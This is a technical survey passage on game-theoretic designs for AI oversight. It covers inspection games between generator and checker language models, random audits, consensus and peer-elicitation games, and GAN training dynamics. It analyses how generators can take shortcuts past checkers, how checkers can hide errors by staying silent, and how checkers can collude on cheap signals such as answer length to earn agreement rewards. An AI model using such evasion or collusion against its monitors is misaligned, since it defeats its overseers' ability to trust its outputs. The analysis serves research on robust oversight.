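Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two language models. The generator gets a private gain Ω from a wrong answer, even if the checker catches it. Its reward is r_M for a wrong answer that the checker catches and r_A otherwise. The checker earns r_catch for each catch, pays r_audit for each check, and pays a further r_fp if the answer it checked was correct. At equilibrium,

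checking rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

share of correct answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

With Ω = 2, r_A − r_M = 8, r_catch = 10, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 0, these formulas give the same 25% and 90% as the worked example. If the owner discouraged needless checks by setting r_fp to 2, the share of correct answers would drop to 75%.

In the experiments, both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The generator wrote a program or declined to answer. The checker then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the checker was silent 99.7% of the time by round 46 of 80.

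Agarwal and colleagues say that the generator improved until checking was no longer worthwhile. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly, since about 60% of the generator's sampled programs for held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training. The checker may instead have been so bad at writing tests that checking was rarely worthwhile.

A controller then chose among eight sets of rewards, switching as the two models adapted. The share of wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% or higher under both sets of fixed rewards and when the generator trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive version gave wrong programs on 56.8% of tasks, compared with 84.0% under the better-performing fixed rewards. But it solved fewer problems, because it declined to answer much more often. Each result comes from a single training run.

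Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but don't test, a way to stop a checker from hiding errors by staying silent. A trusted judge reviews every answer that the checker flags and a random share ρ of the rest. Neither model is told in advance which answers the judge will review. Suppose the judge never errs and the generator's payoffs are those of the worked example. If the checker flags nothing, ρ must be just over 25% to deter shortcuts. If the checker flags 20% of wrong answers, a little over 6% is enough, because the judge then reviews more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

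### Paying to simulate the other player

When the generator is a program, the checker may be able to run a copy of it to see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to do this. In its main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, both get nothing.

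Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice declines. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, a better equilibrium appears. Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts without simulating. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which she declines without simulating, still exists.

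The rates follow the same pattern as in the inspection game. If simulation cost $3,500, Bobble would defect 3.5% of the time and Alice would simulate as often as before. At the original price, Alice could also raise her average gain to about $19,170 by committing to simulate slightly more than five times in six, which would make Bobble always cooperate.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games. Simulation can also leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. The model assumes that the simulated system can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't react to knowing it. Otherwise, Alice could learn little from its good behaviour in the simulation about what it would do with her money.

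### Rewarding content that is easy to check

Penalties for suspicious outputs give a generator a reason to avoid looking suspicious, but no direct reason to be useful. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, study this problem in AI search, where a website owner (the generator) rewrites pages so that a search engine (the checker) will cite them. The owner moves first in each round, after seeing the engine's previous defence.

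Xu and colleagues show that the engine's best penalty gets weaker as suspicious features become more common in good pages, because it then also demotes useful pages, much like a false alarm. In a five-round simulation where the engine only warned about suspicious pages, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims.

Their alternative, VCR (for "verifiable-content rewards"), keeps the penalty but gives a rewrite credit for making facts more prominent if the original page supports them. The engine subtracts this credit, up to a cap, from the page's suspicion score and lists less suspicious pages first. The table shows results for shopping queries. "Visibility removed" is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence took away. Language models scored quality from 0 to 1.

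| Defence | Visibility removed | Change from original visibility | Page quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.724 | 0.506 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | 0.741 | 0.515 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| VCR | 14.4% | 2.2% | 0.760 | 0.520 |

Xu and colleagues add the two visibility figures to get a net score, and VCR scores higher in all nine combinations of dataset and search engine. But the score is higher for rewrites that would have gained a lot of visibility without any defence. The table's figures imply that this gain was about 19% for rewrites made under VCR and less than 1% for those made under the warning. The quality scores are better evidence, and they favour VCR, though by only 0.005 for the answers that users see.

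VCR needed both the reward and the penalty. Without the penalty, website owners collected credit while continuing to manipulate, and the net score turned negative. Without the reward, the net score stayed near zero. When Xu and colleagues told the website's owner exactly how VCR worked, the score fell but stayed well above the warning's score. The credit shows only that the original page supports a claim, so a false claim in the original can also earn credit.

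### When a trained model responds to penalties

The theory assumes that the generator considers both the size of a penalty and its probability. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" more narrowly, to mean that training on a reward makes a behaviour more likely. A penalty can therefore work only if the generator takes shortcuts during training and the checker catches some of them.

This makes rare, large penalties less effective than the theory implies. In the worked example, a penalty of 2,000 at a checking rate of 0.1% should deter shortcuts. But if a batch of training outputs contains 50 shortcuts, the checker has a 95% chance of catching none of them. Most batches therefore reward shortcuts without penalizing any.

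The checking rate needed to deter shortcuts also depends on the training method. Agarwal and colleagues used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. The standard version divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group of seven honest answers and one shortcut, the shortcut scores about +2.65 if the checker skips it and −2.65 if the checker catches it, whatever the size of the penalty. The shortcut's average score is therefore positive when less than half of the outputs are checked, so the 26% rate that deters shortcuts in theory would encourage them here. Methods that don't divide by the spread avoid this.

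Penalties also can't remove mistakes a generator can't avoid, though they can teach it to decline. When Agarwal and colleagues forced their trained generator to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of all the problems. Much of the fall in wrong programs therefore came from declining hard problems.

Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, penalties no longer affect the generator. Checks can still catch its errors, but they make errors less frequent only if the owner uses the results to retrain the generator.

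## Games in which both systems gain by agreeing

In the inspection game, the generator gains when the checker accepts a wrong answer. A designer can remove this conflict of interest by giving both systems the same payoff, which creates a common-interest game. Neither system then has a reason to deceive the other, but the two may earn the highest possible payoff by agreeing on a false answer.

### The consensus game

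A language model can play both roles on the same question. As a generator, it gives each candidate answer a probability, and as a checker, it estimates the probability that a given candidate is correct. The model often favours different answers in the two roles. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, report that this happened on 46% to 69% of questions for two of Meta's open LLaMA language models, depending on the model and the benchmark.

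Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, reconcile the two roles by having them play a game. Each round has four steps:

1. A fair coin sets a hidden "correctness parameter" to "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates.
3. The checker sees the answer and guesses the parameter.
4. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

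Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. A truthful generator outputs "Honolulu" when the parameter is "correct" and "Nairobi" when it is "incorrect", and the checker interprets the answers that way. Both players get 1, the highest possible payoff, every time. They get the same payoff if they reverse the two cities, so that "Nairobi" stands for "correct". This false convention is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone, and they can't gain by switching together either.

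The agreement on "Nairobi" is also stable. If the checker starts reading each city the other way 10% of the time, the generator still does best to say "Nairobi" for "correct", and the checker then does best to return to its old reading. The payoffs don't depend on where Obama was born, so they give the pair no incentive to move towards the truth.

### Messages that the checker ignores

Economists call answers like these cheap talk, because sending one does not itself lower the sender's payoff and the sender can send any answer, true or false. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model is the standard economic model of cheap talk. The prover in the erasure example had less freedom, since it could send "1" only if the digit was 1.

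Cheap talk allows an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message. Here, the generator picks a city at random, the checker always guesses "correct", and each player gets 1/2 on average. Blank messages create the same coordination problem in prover-verifier games.

This equilibrium is just as fragile, but a small disturbance can lead to either convention. If the generator outputs "Honolulu" slightly more often when the parameter is "correct", the pair moves towards the truthful convention. A slight increase in "Nairobi" instead moves the pair towards the false one.

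### Tying the players to their starting beliefs

To avoid false conventions, Jacob and colleagues add a KL penalty like AdvGame's, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting strategies.

The starting strategies are rescaled versions of the model's own probabilities. The model may give a common answer a high probability both when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one. Jacob and colleagues divide each answer's probability by the sum of its probabilities under the two prompts, which favours answers that the model gives mainly when asked for correct ones.

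An algorithm called piKL then updates both players repeatedly. After round t, the generator computes a score for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities:

score = ½ × (checker's average probability for the parameter, given that candidate) + λ × log(starting probability)

new probability ∝ exp[score / (1/(ηt) + λ)].

Here η is a learning rate, and the average covers all rounds so far. The checker's update has the same form with the roles exchanged. Jacob and colleagues set η and λ to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds.

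The table works through one update for a generator whose parameter is "correct". The generator starts out preferring Chicago, while the checker prefers Honolulu.

| Candidate | Generator's starting probability | Checker's probability of "correct" | Score | After the first update | With a divisor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 40% | 80% | 0.31 | 34.0% | 84% |
| Chicago | 50% | 40% | 0.13 | 33.4% | 14% |
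| Nairobi | 10% | 30% | −0.08 | 32.7% | 2% |

For Honolulu, the score is ½ × 0.8 + 0.1 × log 0.4 = 0.31. The divisor in the first update is 1/0.1 + 0.1 = 10.1, which makes the three probabilities almost equal, though Honolulu is now ahead. The divisor shrinks towards 0.1 over later rounds, so differences in score matter much more. The last column assumes that the checker's probabilities stay the same, but in an actual run they also move towards the generator's.

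### What the procedure guarantees

Jacob and colleagues' main guarantee is that the players' average behaviour over many rounds approaches the set of regularised coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a referee repeatedly draws a pair of strategies and tells each player which one to use. The referee's rule for drawing pairs is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using one fixed strategy while the other player kept following instructions. It is "regularised" if the payoffs include the KL penalty. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do some rules that link the two players' choices in ways a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow.

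In the consensus game, the record of past rounds takes the referee's place. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned and what the player did earn. Under piKL, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so regret per round falls towards zero. (Jacob and colleagues also cite a result under which the strategies themselves converge to a regularised Nash equilibrium. It requires a small change to the penalty, which they left out because the strategies settled without it.)

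A second guarantee is that each player's average strategy stays within a KL divergence of about 1/λ from its starting strategy. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which is very loose. A generator could stay within that limit even if it became certain of an answer to which it first gave a probability of 1 in 22,000.

The penalty used in the experiments can also leave the false convention in place. Suppose there are two candidates, and both roles start by favouring the truthful reading by 60% to 40%. At λ = 0.1, the game has one equilibrium in which both players follow the truthful convention more than 99% of the time, and another in which they follow the Nairobi convention about 99% of the time. The Nairobi equilibrium disappears only when λ exceeds about 0.17.

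The algorithm still reaches "Honolulu" in this example because both starting strategies lean that way, as does every later average. If both had initially leaned towards "Nairobi" by the same margin, the same steps would have led to "Nairobi" with more than 99% confidence. The procedure greatly strengthens beliefs that the two roles share, so its accuracy depends on the model being right more often than wrong when its roles agree.

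### Results on LLaMA models

Jacob and colleagues call the method equilibrium ranking. After the last round, it chooses the candidate that one of the players rates highest. The table shows the accuracy of the LLaMA-13B model using the checker's ratings. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are sets of exam questions, RACE-High tests reading comprehension, and HHH tests whether the model can identify the more helpful, honest and harmless response.

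| Benchmark | Generator | Rescaled generator | Checker | Equilibrium ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Much of the improvement over the ordinary generator came from rescaling, before the game was played. Rescaling alone accounts for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained on ARC-Challenge and 11.0 of the 14.9 gained on RACE-High. The game contributed more on MMLU, where rescaling did nothing. On HHH, equilibrium ranking did worse than the checker alone, though it reached 70.6% with different penalties for the two players.

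The gains mostly disappeared when the model generated its own candidate answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, equilibrium ranking scored 23.0% and a simple majority vote scored 22.5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

These 2023 results come from small, early models whose two roles often disagreed. The method has less to reconcile in a model with fewer such conflicts.

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) applies the idea of agreement within a single model to the words of an answer. Each position in a text is a player that picks the most probable word, or piece of a word, given all the others. Any change that benefits one position also makes the whole text more probable, so the players' interests coincide. In one example, this process corrected the capital of Spain from "Barcelona" to "Madrid". But Jafari and colleagues warn that a more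 probable text isn't always correct, and the quality of the final text depends on the starting text and the model.

### The Bayesian Decoding Game

Zhang and colleagues try to deal with the bad equilibria directly in their Bayesian Decoding Game. They start from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can at every point given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. They also require the equilibrium to be "separating", meaning the generator must act differently when the parameter is "correct" than when it is "incorrect".

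This requirement rules out a generator that picks cities at random, but not the Nairobi convention, in which the generator says "Nairobi" in one case and "Honolulu" in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that the game has several equilibria by starting with one separating pair and reversing all its probabilities to get another.

Under the changed payoff, both players get 1 if they rank all the candidates in the same order, minus the largest difference between their probabilities for any candidate. With n candidates, agreement on any of the n! possible orders is an equilibrium, so there are 24 such equilibria with four candidates. Subtracting the difference makes the players match each other more closely, but it doesn't favour any order over another.

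The starting beliefs must therefore again determine which equilibrium the players reach, but they have less influence than in the consensus game because each player responds to the other's latest probabilities rather than the average. In the main version of the update, the penalty also discourages a player from moving away from its latest strategy rather than its starting one.

A second stage looks for "specious" answers, which seem right but are wrong. It labels the top half of the ranking "correct", then gives more and more weight to a separate clarity score until some answers move from one half to the other. Zhang and colleagues treat those answers as suspect. A clearly written false answer that both players rank highly would still be labeled "correct".

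The Bayesian Decoding Game averaged 60.1% across four multiple-choice benchmarks and two sizes of LLaMA model, compared with 59.0% for the consensus game and 50.6% for the generator alone. It scored higher than the consensus game in seven of the eight comparisons and 2.5 points lower in the other.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the consensus game as slow and erratic. In one case it took 3,000 rounds to reach agreement, while their own game typically took fewer than 100. The difference has little practical importance, because Jacob and colleagues report about 40 microseconds per round, so even 5,000 rounds take a fifth of a second. Zhang and colleagues also say the consensus game has no guarantee of convergence, but they overlook the guarantee for average play.

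### Paying checkers for informative agreement

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that the consensus game can reward a checker for approving an answer it judges to be wrong. In their game, several checkers label the generator's answers "correct" or "incorrect", and each checker's payoff depends on how its labels compare with those of the other checkers. The generator is rewarded for matching the majority.

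Simply paying checkers to agree would let them earn full pay by accepting everything. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a scoring rule from Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. It works as follows for two checkers, A and B. Divide the answers into two batches. In each batch, count how often both say "correct" (n₁₁), both say "incorrect" (n₀₀), only A says "correct" (n₁₀) and only B says "correct" (n₀₁). Then compute the determinant

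d = n₁₁ × n₀₀ − n₁₀ × n₀₁.

The payment is the product of the two batches' determinants. With more than two checkers, each receives the sum of its payments from all the pairs it belongs to.

Suppose a batch has ten answers. If both checkers accept five, both reject three, and each accepts one of the remaining two that the other rejects, d is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. If both accept all ten, they agree on every answer, but d is 10 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The rule rewards the checkers only when one checker's labels carry information about the other's.

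The rule also discourages a checker from distorting its judgements. If a checker reverses 10% of its labels at random, the expected determinant is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected payment, which is proportional to the determinant's square, falls by 36%. Kong proves that with at least two checkers and four answers, no strategy has a higher expected payment than truthful reporting, whatever the other checkers do.

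A checker that reverses every label earns as much as a truthful one, because the reversal multiplies the determinant by −1 and leaves its square unchanged. Chen and colleagues also prove that learning converges to a unique truthful equilibrium, assuming that the checkers stay close to truthful strategies. The game has other equilibria farther from truthful strategies, including one in which every checker reverses its labels and one in which every checker accepts everything and earns nothing.

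Kong's theorem also concerns average scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that truthful reports can sometimes earn a negative score, while a checker that always reports "yes" scores zero every time.

### When the checkers share more than the truth

The truthfulness result requires the answers to be similar enough that the checkers' judgements follow the same distribution on each. Judgements on different answers must be independent. Each checker must use the same strategy on every answer, and its report must depend only on its own judgement. Chen and colleagues also treat the checkers' judgements as independent of one another once the truth is known, because the models run separately. Separate runs prevent communication, but models that learned from similar text may still share errors.

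Checkers can also gain by basing their labels on a surface feature that both can see, such as length. Suppose half the answers are correct and half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, have an expected determinant proportional to 0.16. If both label every long answer "correct" and every short one "incorrect", they always agree, and the figure rises to 0.25. Their expected payment is then about 2.4 times as high, although their labels carry no information about correctness.

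Kong's theorem doesn't rule this out, because length is a signal both checkers see in addition to their own judgements. Kong mentions a similar case, in which people agree to answer with the first letter of each question without reading it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls the problem of such "cheap signals" a very strong critique of this kind of scoring. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) pays an AI agent and its overseer according to how much their reports reveal about each other, and they could earn that payment through a shared convention too.

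Chen and colleagues tested their method with three checkers of about 7 billion parameters each. The table compares the accuracy of the same three models' majority votes under each method.

| Benchmark | Generator's ranking | Equilibrium ranking | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.0% | 77.5% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

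The gains are large on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, every method did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

One checker's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57.2% to 86.2%. The weaker checkers probably improved because the updates pulled their labels towards those of the strongest, which scored 82.9% on its own. The same pull would spread a mistake if most of the checkers shared it. The theorem doesn't explain the gains, because it is about reporting a judgement honestly, and honest reporting can't make a poor judgement better.

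### What keeps a convention tied to the truth

A generator and a checker that are rewarded only for agreeing can settle on a private convention, in which messages have a consistent meaning that differs from the ordinary one. More training can strengthen this convention without making the messages more accurate. Preventing this requires an outside anchor, meaning information that depends on the truth and that the players can't change by adapting to each other. In the consensus game, the language model's starting beliefs serve as the anchor, but those beliefs include the model's mistakes.

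A stronger anchor is a set of answers that the owner has independently verified as correct or incorrect. The owner can mix these in at random and reward a checker for labelling them correctly. How well this works depends on the checker's reward for the remaining answers.

Suppose a checker can judge answers with 90% accuracy, but its partner labels them by length, which gives the right label half the time. The checker gets 1 point for each correct label on answers with a known truth, and 1 point for each label that matches its partner's on the rest. If a share s of the answers have a known truth, labelling by length earns an average of (1 − s) + 0.5s points per answer, and honest judgement earns 0.5(1 − s) + 0.9s. Honest judgement therefore earns more only if s is above about 56%. If the owner gives no points for agreement, honest judgement earns 0.9s and labelling by length earns 0.5s, so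 honest judgement earns more whenever s is above zero.

Judging an answer usually takes more effort than measuring its length. If the extra effort lowers the checker's payoff by 0.05 per answer, the required share is 12.5% without payments for agreement and 61% with them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves a similar, more general result. Under natural conditions, an owner who combines spot checks with any of the widely applicable agreement-based schemes the paper examines needs at least as much ground truth as one who uses spot checks alone.

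## Whether training reaches the equilibrium and stays there

Well-chosen payoffs can make correct answers an equilibrium, but training still has to reach it. In the solving-and-guessing game, a generator and a checker cycled when each kept switching to its best response to the other. Neural networks learn through small gradient steps instead of sudden switches, but small steps can also fail to reach an equilibrium, even in very simple games.

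### Gradient steps that spiral outward

Suppose the generator chooses a number x and the checker chooses a number y. The checker's payoff is f(x, y) = xy, and the generator's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player gains by changing its number. The game is bilinear, meaning the payoff is linear in each number when the other is fixed.

In simultaneous training, both players take a gradient step at the same time, each improving its own payoff against the other's current number. With a step size of 0.1, the generator lowers x by 0.1y and the checker raises y by 0.1x. From x = 1 and y = 0, the first step leads to x = 1 and y = 0.1, which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. Every later step multiplies the distance by the same factor, because each step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. After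 1,000 steps, the pair is about 145 times as far away as at the start. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps diverge in bilinear games at any constant step size.

### Updates that counter the rotation

If the players take turns, the checker responds to the generator's new number instead of its old one. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever at a distance that varies by only about 5%.

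The average of all the points visited can still approach the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves that the error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of alternating steps. The result covers zero-sum games with restricted strategies, such as probabilities, if some equilibrium lies away from the boundary. However, engineers usually deploy the network from the last training step, which may still be circling the equilibrium.

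The extragradient method brings the last point itself to the equilibrium. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and uses that gradient to step from its original position. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient there lowers x by 0.01 and raises y by 0.1, so the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0).

Optimistic methods avoid computing the second gradient. They use the last observed gradient to predict the next one, as *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) explains. Each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

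Lookahead is another remedy that adds little computation. After several ordinary steps, both players move part of the way back to where they were before those steps. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) proves that simultaneous training with lookahead converges on bilinear games. The table compares the methods at a step size of 0.1, with lookahead going halfway back after every ten steps.

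| Update | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 times |
| Alternating | Within about 5% of the starting distance |
| Extragradient | 0.7% |
| Optimistic | 0.6% |
| Lookahead | 0.003% |

These figures assume exact gradients, but neural network training estimates gradients from random batches of data, which adds noise. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) note in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that this noise can stop extragradient and optimistic methods from converging unless engineers reduce it or adjust the step sizes.

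### A general test for stability

Close to an equilibrium, any smooth update rule acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, the Jacobian of the joint update. Its entries measure how much each updated number changes when each current number changes slightly. For simultaneous steps in the bilinear game, its rows are (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1).

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian show whether a small error grows or shrinks. Here they are 1 ± 0.1i, and both have an absolute value of √1.01, or about 1.005, the same factor as before. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) give the general rule in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. Training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and generally doesn't if any has an absolute value above 1. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

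We can also apply the test to the gradients themselves, before choosing a step size. Suppose the Jacobian of the players' gradient directions has eigenvalues −a ± bi, where a measures the pull towards the equilibrium and b the rotation around it. Simultaneous steps of size h converge if

h < 2a / (a² + b²).

With a = b = 1, training converges at any step size below 1. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the step size must be below about 0.02. In the bilinear game, a is zero, so no step size is small enough for training to converge.

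The test covers only small disturbances near an equilibrium. It can't tell us whether training from random starting weights will ever get that close.

### The Dirac-GAN with and without a gradient penalty

Mescheder and colleagues apply the test to the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with one adjustable number per player. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The checker scores an output x as ψx, and a higher score means x is more likely to have come from the generator. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

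Suppose θ starts above zero. The checker raises ψ, which pushes θ towards zero. ψ is largest when θ reaches zero, so the generator overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. With the original GAN loss, the gradient field linearized at the equilibrium has eigenvalues ±0.5i, so θ and ψ circle the equilibrium without being pulled towards it.

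There is no pull because a checker facing a perfect generator has no reason to flatten its slope. When θ = 0, real and generated outputs are identical, so every value of ψ gives the checker the same payoff. A gradient penalty supplies a reason by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the checker's payoff. The equilibrium doesn't move, because ψ is already zero there, but the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

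The table gives the long-run change in distance for simultaneous steps of 0.1.

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Change in distance per step | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | +0.12% | Spirals outward |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | −0.38% | Spirals inward |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | −5.0% | Approaches without circling |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | −1.3% | Approaches without circling, but more slowly |

Raising the penalty above γ = 1 keeps the checker's slope so small that the generator gets little guidance, so a larger penalty is not always better.

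For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with a penalty on the checker's gradient at real data converges if it starts near the equilibrium. They assume that the generator can match the data exactly and that the checker can detect any mismatch. In their image experiments, which included pictures of faces 1,024 pixels across, training was stable with the penalty, but without it the generators soon produced only a few kinds of picture.

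The Dirac-GAN may exaggerate the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that, under some further assumptions, ordinary GAN training is locally stable if the data are spread smoothly over the whole space. Natural images probably aren't, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise. Convergence in the Dirac-GAN also isn't necessary for good results, since engineers have successfully used WGAN-GP, a popular GAN that fails to converge on it.

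### Letting the checker learn faster

Engineers also try to stabilise training by giving the checker a higher learning rate, so that it stays close to its best response as the generator changes. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, prove that this converges under several conditions:

- Both learning rates shrink over time, and the generator's shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the checker's approaches zero.
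- The gradients change smoothly, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU units, and the weights stay bounded.
- If the generator stopped changing, the checker would settle at a stable point that depends smoothly on the generator.
- The generator would settle too if the checker were always at that point.

Their experiments instead used learning rates chosen by trial. The proof therefore doesn't directly apply to them, though separate rates did improve the results.

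The Dirac-GAN breaks the third condition. Whenever θ isn't zero, the checker can gain by making its slope steeper, so it has no stable point. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates didn't help there. Separate rates don't help in the bilinear game either. With step sizes h₁ and h₂, each simultaneous step has eigenvalues of absolute value √(1 + h₁h₂), which is above 1 whatever the ratio of h₁ to h₂.

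### Local Nash and local minimax points

Gradient steps explore only nearby strategies, so researchers ask whether a pair of strategies is locally optimal. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by slightly changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong standard for GANs, because the checker is meant to respond to the generator.

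They propose the local minimax point instead. Here, the checker can't gain by a small change, and the generator can't gain by a small change once the checker has made its own small adjustment in response. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the reverse is false. One of their examples is

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²,

where the generator chooses x to lower f and the checker chooses y to raise it. At x = y = 0, the generator could lower f by moving x in either direction if y stayed fixed, so this is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the generator moves to x, the checker's best response is y = 2.5x, and f rises to 5.25x². The generator would lose by moving, so this is a local minimax point.

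Whether training settles at the equilibrium depends on the learning rates. If the checker learns τ times as fast as the generator, the gradient directions lead towards the equilibrium when τ is above 1, away from it when τ is below 1, and only around it when τ = 1. At τ = 2, the eigenvalues are about −1 ± 6.4i, so training converges if the generator's step size is below about 0.048.

Jin and colleagues prove that, as τ grows without limit, the stable points of gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that each strict local minimax point (one that passes a test on second derivatives) is stable for every τ above some finite value. Any other stationary point that meets the paper's regularity conditions becomes unstable once τ is high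 enough. In the example, the required value is 1, but it differs from point to point, and an engineer doesn't know in advance where training will end up.

The example also shows that the full title of Heusel and colleagues' paper overstates the result in saying that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The example meets their conditions on how the two players settle, and training with a much faster checker converges to x = y = 0, which isn't a local Nash equilibrium.

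Some games have no local minimax point for training to find. Jin and colleagues discuss the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y. If y can range from −2π to 2π, the generator's best choice when it moves first is x = 0. But the checker's best response jumps from near −π to near π as x goes from slightly negative to slightly positive. Small changes in y can't follow that jump, so gradient steps can't track the best response.

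These results also depend on the game being zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a slow generator facing a checker that always plays its best response has the same gradient as a leader that anticipates that response. This isn't true of other games. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) treats learning at different speeds and learning as a leader as separate processes. In the erasure example, the two processes led to opposite outcomes, and only the prover that looked ahead hid its evidence.

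### Where trained GANs stop

Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-checker experiments showed that none of their six GANs had reached a Nash equilibrium. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, came to the same conclusion by measuring curvature. They trained two kinds of GAN on simple one-dimensional data, handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, then computed eigenvalues at the end of training to measure the curvature.

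Most of the generator-checker pairs had reached points that were stable when both players kept learning. But the generator was never at a minimum of its own loss. Some small change would always have lowered that loss if the checker had stayed fixed. Such a point can still be stable because the checker's response removes the gain, as in the game −x² + 5xy − y².

Berard and colleagues also found large imaginary parts in the eigenvalues, so real GANs rotate around their resting points much as the Dirac-GAN does. Computing eigenvalues for a large network is slow, so they suggest a measure that takes less computation. They draw a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones and, at points along it, record the angle between the line and the players' gradients. If the game has only attraction and no rotation, the gradients point along the line towards the final weights and reverse just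 beyond them. Rotation produces a bump in the measure near the final weights.

The generators made good pictures even though they weren't at Nash equilibria. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) gives a simple case where this can happen in theory. As the amount of data grows, the generator at a certain non-Nash point approaches the true distribution, and gradient training is nearly stable there.

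Local minimax points may not explain all of these results. A local minimax point requires the checker to be at a minimum of its own loss, but in the non-saturating GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the checker wasn't at a minimum either. That game also isn't zero-sum, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Training that settles on a loop

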